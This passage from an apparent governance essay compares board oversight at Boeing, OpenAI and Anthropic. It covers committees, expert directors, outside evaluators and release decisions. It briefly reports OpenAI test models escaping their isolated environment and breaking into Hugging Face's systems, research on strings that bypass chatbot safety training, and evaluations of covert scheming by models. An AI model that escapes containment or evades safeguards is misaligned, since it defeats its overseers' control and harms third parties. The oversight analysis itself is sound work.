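But the board already had some relevant experience. Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral and nuclear-trained submarine officer. Eleven days after the second crash, he sent Muilenburg an article and pointed out a comment suggesting the pilots were at fault. Another director, Arthur Collins, had been more useful. On March 15 he proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded David Calhoun, the lead director, of their time on the board of Medtronic, a medical device maker, where Collins had begun every board meeting with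 product safety before turning to finances.

At least two of Boeing's directors had seen how a board can oversee safety, but neither seems to have pushed for such oversight until after the second crash. Enron's audit committee had similarly left its expertise unused. Zurn treated Collins's emails as evidence that the directors knew what had been missing. Her reading is fair, but it means that Collins, by finally speaking up, gave the shareholders some of their best evidence.

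### The settlement and the safety committee

The two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, apparently the sixth largest settlement of its kind, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the money, less their lawyers' fees, went to the company. The directors' insurers paid all of it, which makes the sum less frightening to other directors than it looks.

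Zurn approved the settlement in February 2022. Boeing's main commitments, as the shareholders' law firm lists them in Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, were to:

- elect one more director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight
- ensure that at least three directors have a background of this kind
- run a five-year ombudsperson program, through which employees can raise safety concerns
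- have the chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer report to the board's safety committee
- keep the jobs of chief executive and board chair separate.

Boeing had a year to find the extra director, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*.

The settlement defines expertise far more loosely than the SEC does. Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* still contain its wording, "knowledge, experience, and/or expertise" in aviation, engineering "and/or" product safety oversight. Any one of these in any one field is enough, so a software engineer who had never worked on an aircraft might qualify. The ombudsperson role also has a weakness, because whoever holds it reports to a member of management, the chief aerospace safety officer.

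The Aerospace Safety Committee is older than the settlement. The board first set up a temporary committee in April 2019 to review how Boeing designs and builds aircraft. Giambastiani, its chairman, was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. The board created the permanent committee that August on the temporary committee's recommendation, and Boeing announced that Giambastiani would chair it too. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires at least three independent directors, but requires them to have relevant expertise only "to the extent possible". Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) used the same phrase.

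The more important change is probably that the chief executive and the chief aerospace safety officer now report to the committee independently of each other (Boeing, 2022). In 2018 nearly everything the directors heard from inside the company about the Lion Air crash came from Muilenburg. The committee also met 12 times in 2024, according to Fintool's *David Joyce*, a profile of its chair, while a large bank's risk committee has to meet only four times a year.

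### The door plug and the expert panel

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the plane made an emergency landing at Portland (Roberts, 2024, *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture 'Inadequate and Confusing'*). An expert panel was already close to finishing a review of Boeing's safety management that Congress had ordered in 2020. The FAA had chosen the panel's members, who included specialists from NASA.

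The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its findings appeared that February as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel did not investigate the door plug or any other accident, but it wrote that serious quality problems that emerged during its work had added to its concerns. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but many employees didn't know what the procedures were for or what they themselves were supposed to do.

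| What Boeing introduced | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| An online portal for confidential safety reports | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
| A new management structure for employees who do certification work for the FAA | Less room for interference, but some engineers still answered to their old supervisors |
| Product safety as a factor in executives' bonuses | It accounted for about 4% of the annual award for 2022 |
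| A dashboard of safety measures | Employees and some managers hardly knew about it |

The second row concerns more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to act independently of the company. The panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against them through their pay or furlough ranking. Some told the panel that their bosses treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. An AI developer's own evaluation staff are in a similar position but lack the formal status of acting for a regulator.

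Managers also had a conflict of interest, because Boeing could ask them to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chains. This made some employees hesitate to report anything. When employees told their managers about a problem in person, the report did not always enter the company's safety system. The panel also asked for figures showing whether Boeing's changes to the certification unit had worked, and Boeing provided none.

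The panel reported much less about the directors. It interviewed one of them and studied a proxy statement. It mentioned the safety committee in only one of its 53 recommendations, which was that Boeing send the committee the results of work on safety feedback from outsiders. The panel did not recommend appointing more experts as directors.

### Boeing in 2025 and 2026

The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and began tracking Boeing's progress on them, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Meanwhile, Boeing replaced most of its board. Bradley Tilden, a former chief executive of Alaska Airlines' parent company, became the 12th member and, by Boeing's count, the tenth new director since 2019. The candidates Boeing presented to shareholders in March 2026 included Stayce Harris, a retired United Airlines pilot and former inspector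 general of the Air Force. Boeing's *Corporate Governance* page also lists a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

This board has far more relevant experience than the one that approved the 737 MAX. But an amendment in December 2025 kept the charter's phrase "to the extent possible," so a future board could let the safety committee's expertise lapse without violating the charter.

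### Too late, or too far from the factory?

A defender of expert directors could argue that they came too late for a fair test. The extra director required by the settlement had probably served two years or less when the door plug failed. Boeing's habits were much older. In 2009, it told the FAA that a formal safety management system would probably bring it only small benefits. James Reason, the safety scholar whose model the panel used, wrote that a safety culture "emerges gradually" from practical measures, and that a conversion after a disaster often doesn't last. Expert directors may also have prevented accidents without anyone knowing.

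The timing is a better excuse for the newest directors than for the safety committee, which had existed for more than four years by January 2024. The committee's first chairman had spent his career in nuclear submarines, where safety engineering is very demanding.

The other explanation is that directors can't use their expertise to improve safety on the factory floor when managers control the information passing between the two. The FAA panel's findings fit this explanation better. If a mechanic tells her supervisor about a hazard and the supervisor doesn't record it, the safety committee won't hear about it, even if many of its members are pilots. After the panel reported, the Senate Commerce Committee issued a statement calling for safety management systems that exist "not in name – but in reality".

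The panel found strong evidence that reporting was broken. But it barely examined the board and did not compare Boeing with a manufacturer that had no expert directors, so its evidence on whether such directors helped is weak. Both explanations could be partly right, since a director needs time to learn where reporting breaks down and authority to fix it.

An AI version of the expert rule should therefore let the people who run a developer's evaluations take their results straight to the directors, and it should give the directors a say in those people's pay and dismissal. This reporting line would have to end at the board, unlike that of Boeing's ombudsperson, who reports to a manager.

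## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of directors with the power to stop the release of an AI model. At least two of its members are AI researchers, so it would satisfy almost any AI version of the financial expert rule. It is less clear whether the SSC can hire its own technical advisers or has staff to help it check what managers report.

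A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that develops the models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

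### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but that wasn't enough to keep him out. A committee that halted a very profitable model could come under similar pressure.

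The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to Stokel-Walker, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. According to Fortune (2025), however, the directors' concerns about Altman's leadership and communication particularly involved AI safety.

Whichever account is right, the review is a useful example of a board hiring outside counsel to investigate a question about the chief executive. The directors evidently needed no special rule to do so. But the review came too late to help the directors who had dismissed Altman, and a law firm can't judge whether a model is dangerous.

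OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. It appointed chief executive Sam Altman and five of its technical leaders, including the heads of safety systems and security, so managers were helping to oversee their own work. That changed in September 2024, when Altman left and independent directors took over. Fortune (2024) reported that the SSC, which had previously only made recommendations, could now delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns.

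### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit, and OpenAI made commitments to each so that they would not object. The most detailed public version of these commitments is a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), which covers the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the two boards in paragraphs 8 to 16.

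| Paragraph | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| 9 | The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation, keeps the powers it received in September 2024, and gets an "effective approval right" by contract over the company's actions on safety and security |
| 10 | The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings |
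| 11 | The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others |
| 13 | The company provides the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more Foundation director serves only on the Foundation's board |
| 15 | A majority of the company's directors are independent |
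| 16 | The company has audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees, all made up of independent directors |

Paragraph 11 is the most important because it lets the SSC stop a release if it decides that a risk threshold is too high or that the tests behind a safety claim were too weak. OpenAI writes its own thresholds, so an overseer that could only enforce them would be working within limits set by management. Under the company's own procedures, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release.

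Directors may understand a risk and still take it for profit, a problem that paragraph 8 addresses and the bank risk rule did not. OpenAI's directors must leave shareholders' profits out of any safety decision and instead consider the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. This is a better instruction than most boards have, but it would be hard to prove that a director had disobeyed it.

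Under paragraph 10, the chair receives everything that managers regularly send the company's directors, plus anything else those directors receive about AI safety and security. Managers therefore can't brief the company's board on a problem and leave him out. But he would not learn of a problem that managers keep from both boards. Boeing's directors never heard that MCAS depended on a single sensor, so a right to see their papers would not have revealed it.

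The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announces much the same commitments, including the power to halt a release. OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over the memorandum.

The contract behind the approval right is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, complains that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a model surely counts. Resuming testing after a security problem probably does too, because the memorandum lets the SSC oversee both model development and deployment, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI interprets the phrase.

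### Who pays for the committee's experts?

The memorandum does not explicitly give the SSC the right to hire its own advisers at OpenAI's expense, a right that audit committees of listed companies have had since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Paragraph 13 comes closest to Rule 10A-3. It requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models, tools and employees, without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The right of access makes paragraph 13 stronger than Rule 10A-3 in one respect, since the rule doesn't give advisers access to anything.

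But paragraph 13 is about help from inside OpenAI. If the SSC doubted the company's tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could ask for two of the company's evaluation staff to repeat them. Those staff would know the systems well, but they might be checking a colleague's work, and in a few weeks they would return to jobs under the same managers. Boeing engineers who certified planes for the FAA had a similar problem. In addition, the Foundation's full board, not the SSC, decides what the Foundation needs, and in early September 2026 nine of that board's ten directors were also directors of the company.

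Paragraph 20 shows that the negotiators knew how to write a funded right to outside expertise. It lets the attorney general hire experts or consultants at his or her sole discretion, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. These experts may review only the transactions for which the Foundation must give 21 days' notice, so the paragraph does not cover hiring one to examine a dangerous model. The transactions are a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California.

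The difference may have an innocent explanation. The attorney general is an outsider who needs a contract to be reimbursed, whereas the SSC belongs to a nonprofit that could easily afford a team of technical advisers. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation announced in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. But the SSC might still have to ask the full board for money to hire them, which is what Congress wanted audit committees to avoid.

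The written consent that defines the SSC's powers, which the board approved on September 15, 2024, may give it clearer authority. The memorandum quotes only one line of the consent, about overseeing safety processes, and Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release the document two years later. If the consent contains an adviser clause like the one in section 301, OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing it.

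OpenAI's 2024 announcements suggest that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) depended on management for information, much as Enron's directors did. In May, OpenAI said that the company, not the committee, would "retain and consult" outside experts to support the SSC's work. In September, it said that company leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases and that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments.

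OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. If it lists its stock, Rule 10A-3 would cover its audit committee but not the SSC, which belongs to the nonprofit.

### Kolter and Christiano

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. His research includes attacks on AI models, and in 2023 he and several colleagues showed that automatically generated strings of text could get leading chatbots to ignore their safety training. His experience with how safeguards fail is directly relevant to claims about them.

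Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. He led OpenAI's work on aligning language models until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He left OpenAI long enough ago to meet the three-year limit that the Federal Reserve sets for chairs of bank risk committees.

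Both men would count as AI technical experts even under a narrow definition, and their reputations would give them some weight as directors against a famous chief executive. If either resigned over a release, it would be front-page news.

Christiano also differs from the financial experts who seem to have gone along with their banks' risk-taking before 2008. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wants outsiders to judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. To its credit, the Foundation appointed him knowing that he held such views.

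The other members OpenAI named in 2024 were Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Quora's chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. The fee ban in Rule 10A-3 would not cover this relationship, because the money goes from the director's company to OpenAI.

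### Two delays and a security incident

Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. He said the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

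This is better evidence of a working committee than anything in the records of Enron's audit committee or SVB's risk committee. The informal delays may be the more encouraging part, because they suggest the members read the evidence and found gaps in it. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, leaves out which models the SSC delayed, for how long and why, so a delay could have been a week to finish paperwork or a month to fix a weak safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean managers respect the SSC, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

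In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the investigations that followed.

OpenAI assigned the SSC to oversee its investigation. The company has not made clear whether managers told the committee about earlier warning signs, which Not For Private Gain considers one of the main things the public needs to know. The incident happened during testing, before any release. A committee that mainly reviews finished models could miss such a problem even if its members were leading AI researchers.

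More broadly, the coalition found no public evidence in its September 2026 report that the Foundation had staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its general operations, but it had no chief executive, and the SSC consisted entirely of part-time directors. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13. It also quoted testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor had described it as a grantmaking organization and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

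Taylor's answer is less damning than the coalition suggests, since an overseer doesn't need to do research. But someone does need to read the test results between meetings, and Kolter has a university department to run. The coalition relied on an absence of public information, which is weak evidence about what happens in private. OpenAI could refute the complaint by naming the staff or saying how many there are. The coalition asked OpenAI to include such figures in its first annual report on its mission.

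The coalition had also complained that Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board, with the deadline in paragraph 14 approaching in late October. Christiano, who is not on the coalition's list of directors, has since become the second. According to Stokel-Walker, he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment gave the SSC more expertise, but he is another director, not a member of staff. The larger change came in November, when OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company and to send their full findings to the SSC.

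### Four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with four organizations. Each has its own assignment:

- METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns by trying to earn rewards. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
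- Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It planned to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Goodfire is studying the computations inside OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers make them safer.
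- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior in its models.

OpenAI chose these organizations and the SSC did not hire them, so they are not board-hired technical advisers. Transluce has published the clearest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. The other three may have different financial terms. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described a policy of offering payment to all outside assessors, some of whom declined it, and never making it depend on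 the results.

Refusing a fee removes only one reason to please OpenAI. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access, and the details are still open, so it has something to lose by annoying OpenAI. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

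The rules on publication have improved since 2025, when OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has agreed to similar redactions, but OpenAI can't request one simply because a finding is unfavorable. To publish something an employee told it, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, unless Apollo can establish the point independently. Both assessors can tell readers if these limits affected their conclusions.

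Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had earlier published principles for its assessors that included time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so if a model goes on sale in the meantime.

The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the committee can read all the assessors' reports in full. This access matters most for unreleased models, because the public version of Transluce's report will contain no results about them.

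Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the SSC, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. An audit committee can settle similar disputes between its auditor and management, but only if someone tells it about them, and nobody told WorldCom's audit committee. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which would make it hard for the SSC to remain unaware of these disputes.

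The table compares Transluce with two kinds of expert that a board or regulator can hire directly.

| | Audit committee's adviser | Attorney general's expert under paragraph 20 | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The committee | The attorney general | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| Who pays? | The company, in an amount the committee sets | The Foundation | No fee; OpenAI covers some costs |
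| Who sets the scope? | The committee | The memorandum, which limits it to certain transactions | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement |
| Who gets the full findings? | The committee | The attorney general | OpenAI and the SSC |

The weakest part of the arrangement is its scope. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", which Anthropic has since given to METR's staff, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything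 substantive.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Those are fair points about a first attempt, and as Mowshowitz argues, it is good that credible evaluators are there at all. But Apollo does not consider the terms good enough for a credible embedded evaluation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

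A financial auditor who could examine only part of one subsidiary's accounts would refuse to give an opinion on the whole company. Apollo may similarly have to decline to give an overall opinion in its report. The SSC did not negotiate Apollo's terms, but it can reject the result and block the release of OpenAI's next model until an assessor has had enough access to answer the question.

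## Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in its November listing, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Alphabet and Meta also build frontier models and have followed the audit committee rules for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic sells little except AI, so much of what it tells investors depends on what its models can do and whether it can release them safely.

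### The audit committee

Rule 10A-3 now applies to Anthropic's audit committee, but newly listed companies can comply in stages. The committee needs one independent member at first, a majority within 90 days, and only independent members within a year. Nasdaq also requires at least three members by then.

Anthropic has few directors to choose from for its audit committee. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the seven board seats as of October 7. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, held two. The preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, a venture capital investor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The Trust's fourth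 seat was vacant. The Amodeis can't serve on the audit committee because they are managers, so that board could have supplied at most four members.

It is unclear which directors serve on Anthropic's audit committee, or whom the board regards as the committee's financial expert. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October prospectus, names the members of the safety and risk committee but not the audit committee. Anthropic doesn't have to name the expert until its first annual report, due in early 2027.

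Anthropic should have little trouble with the financial expert rule. Liddell, the obvious candidate, was chief financial officer of Microsoft and then of General Motors, so he should have all five attributes in the SEC's definition. Hastings and Narasimhan have both run large listed companies, which would probably satisfy Nasdaq's easier test but not necessarily the SEC's.

### What a controlled company can skip

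Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors. The Trust's right to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

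The audit committee rule has no such exemption. Congress ordered it in section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and Nasdaq can't waive a requirement that the SEC imposes on the exchange. Treating accounts differently also makes sense because a controlling owner can replace bad managers without help from independent directors, but may profit from misleading accounts at other shareholders' expense.

The usual argument for the exemption applies poorly to Anthropic because it assumes an owner with a lot of money at stake, and the trustees have none. Using the exemption for the nominating committee would also be awkward. Bedford and colleagues found that powerful chief executives tend to get weaker accounting experts, partly through social ties to the directors who choose them. At Anthropic, one of those directors is the chief executive's sister. The Trust's right to elect four directors limits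 her influence but doesn't eliminate it.

### The safety and risk committee

Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the safety and risk committee in late October, according to KSL. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. Neither account mentions an expertise requirement for members or a power to hire advisers. The board may have granted such a power, but no securities rule required it to.

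| | Audit committee | Safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Must it exist? | Yes, by law | No, the board chose to create it |
| Who can join? | Independent directors only, after the first year | Whichever directors the board picks |
| Do members need particular skills? | Yes, under Nasdaq's rules on financial skill | Only if the board says so |
| Must the company disclose whether it has an expert? | Yes | No |
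| Can it hire advisers at the company's expense? | Yes, by law | Only if the board allows it |
| Does it appoint the outside checker? | Yes, the auditor | Only if the board gives it that job |

Neither member is an AI researcher. Narasimhan is a doctor who ran drug development at Novartis before becoming its chief executive, so he knows what it takes to convince a skeptical regulator that a product is safe. That experience is useful on this committee, and a broad definition of an AI technical expert might count it, along with Liddell's years at Microsoft. A narrow definition, limited to people with experience of evaluations, would exclude both men. Under an AI version of the financial expert rule, Anthropic might then have to report that its safety committee had no expert, while OpenAI could name two. Dario Amodei is an AI researcher, but he can't be the one who checks his own company's claims.

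The Trust could fix this with one appointment if its fourth board seat is still vacant. Few people would qualify, because the appointee would need to understand evaluations, have no ties to a rival and be able to challenge seven famous founders.

The audit committee might be able to share some of its power with the safety committee. On November 2, Anthropic amended its prospectus to warn that its models may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The warning is part of the registration statement, so investors could sue the directors under section 11 of the Securities Act if it is false. A director's main defense is to have investigated with reasonable care. Listing has therefore given Anthropic's directors a personal reason to check at least some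 of what the company says about its models.

An audit committee can hire advisers only for its own duties, which mainly concern accounts and audits, so it couldn't easily justify a general inquiry into biological weapons. But it could reasonably hire an AI specialist to check a technical statement that affects the company's financial reports, which would be an indirect way to get a safety adviser.

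### Who decides on a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general use.

The prospectus is not very clear about who makes that decision. Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who had not seen any explicit requirement that the company defer to its board. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, is more specific. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can proceed. Ordinary releases therefore don't need a vote by the directors or the trustees. OpenAI also leaves the ordinary decision to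 its chief executive, but its Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to halt a release.

The policy makes an exception when the case for releasing a model relies heavily on the argument that rival models are already about as dangerous, so one more would add little risk. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic's managers might make this argument, for example, about a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon and has imperfect safeguards.

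Anthropic was right to single out this argument. It can be true for each company separately, but if every developer accepts it, the total risk can keep rising without anyone approving it. Managers also find the argument most tempting when they are losing customers to a rival.

But someone has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the argument. A report might give three reasons for releasing a model and mention competitors only in the third. Managers write the reports, so they would probably judge this first, and they could avoid a vote by giving the other two reasons more weight. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. A director who understood the evaluations could notice that the first two reasons were weak. She would have to read the report before the release, though, and the policy, as Sharma describes it, requires her approval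 only after someone has classified the report correctly.

Delay is also expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of about $17 billion, and Rijo puts its commitments to buy computing power and other infrastructure at about $895 billion. Much of that money would still come due during a pause. Sharma suggests that boards have the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. This is a good suggestion, because directors who first learn the cost when they need a delay are more likely to decide the company can't afford it. Liddell is unusually well qualified to follow up on it.

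### The Trust

Anthropic's directors are allowed to put the public's interests ahead of profit because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this permission was not enough, because it did not make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. The company therefore created the Trust, which can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Those four could in turn overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

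Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The Trust's majority is only one seat, so a vacancy among its directors could leave the board tied. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie under the company's charter as it stood in early October. If the three directors elected by the Trust had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the listing, so the rule may have changed.

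In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds mostly support this second point. According to the prospectus, trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks.

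Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, comes closest to a technical expert. He is a Harvard physicist and former dean of science who had been advising his faculty on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). As an adviser, he helped researchers get access to AI models, including Anthropic's, and worked on guidance for using them. That work is different from testing whether a model is dangerous, but a physicist who has spent decades working with measurements is probably better than most directors at spotting conclusions the data don't support.

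The trustees may have a way to fill the gap. According to a post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. If this is accurate, it is the closest thing Anthropic has to an audit committee's authority to hire its own advisers, although approving a reviewer is a weaker power than choosing one. A single blog post is thin evidence for such an important power. The trustees can also comment publicly on a regular basis, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's annual account of progress toward its mission, ends with a commentary from the Trust.

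Listing has made the Trust easier to examine, because the agreement that governs it was secret until Anthropic filed it with the prospectus. But few outsiders can enforce the agreement. Sharma reports that investors must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before they sue, and keep that stake until the case ends. Reuters expected the company to be worth about $1.5 trillion, so a stake of that size could cost well over $100 billion. The limit applies only to enforcing the trust agreement, so shareholders could still try to sue the directors for failing to oversee safety, as Boeing's shareholders did.

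### METR's access

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six members of METR's staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

These are better terms than OpenAI's embedded assessors have, and much better than Andersen had at WorldCom. An evaluator who can investigate for herself may find problems that nobody thought to put in a system card. The right to publish matters almost as much, because directors then don't depend on managers to pass on bad news.

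Anthropic compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fairly describes their access, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and a government agency decides what they look at, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it. METR's position is stronger in one respect, because bank examiners' findings are usually confidential, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank.

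The six work for METR, not for Anthropic's managers or its board. It is unclear whether the directors or trustees had any say in choosing METR, or whether they can direct its work. If they can't, METR is an embedded assessor but not a board-hired technical adviser, however good its access. If Narasimhan doubted the company's claim that a model falls short of the threshold for new biological weapons, he could ask METR to look into it, but METR might have other priorities or lack the right specialists. To be sure of an answer, his committee would need the authority and the money to hire someone else, and that person would need the same access as METR's staff.

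## How a director and a hired adviser could check one safety claim

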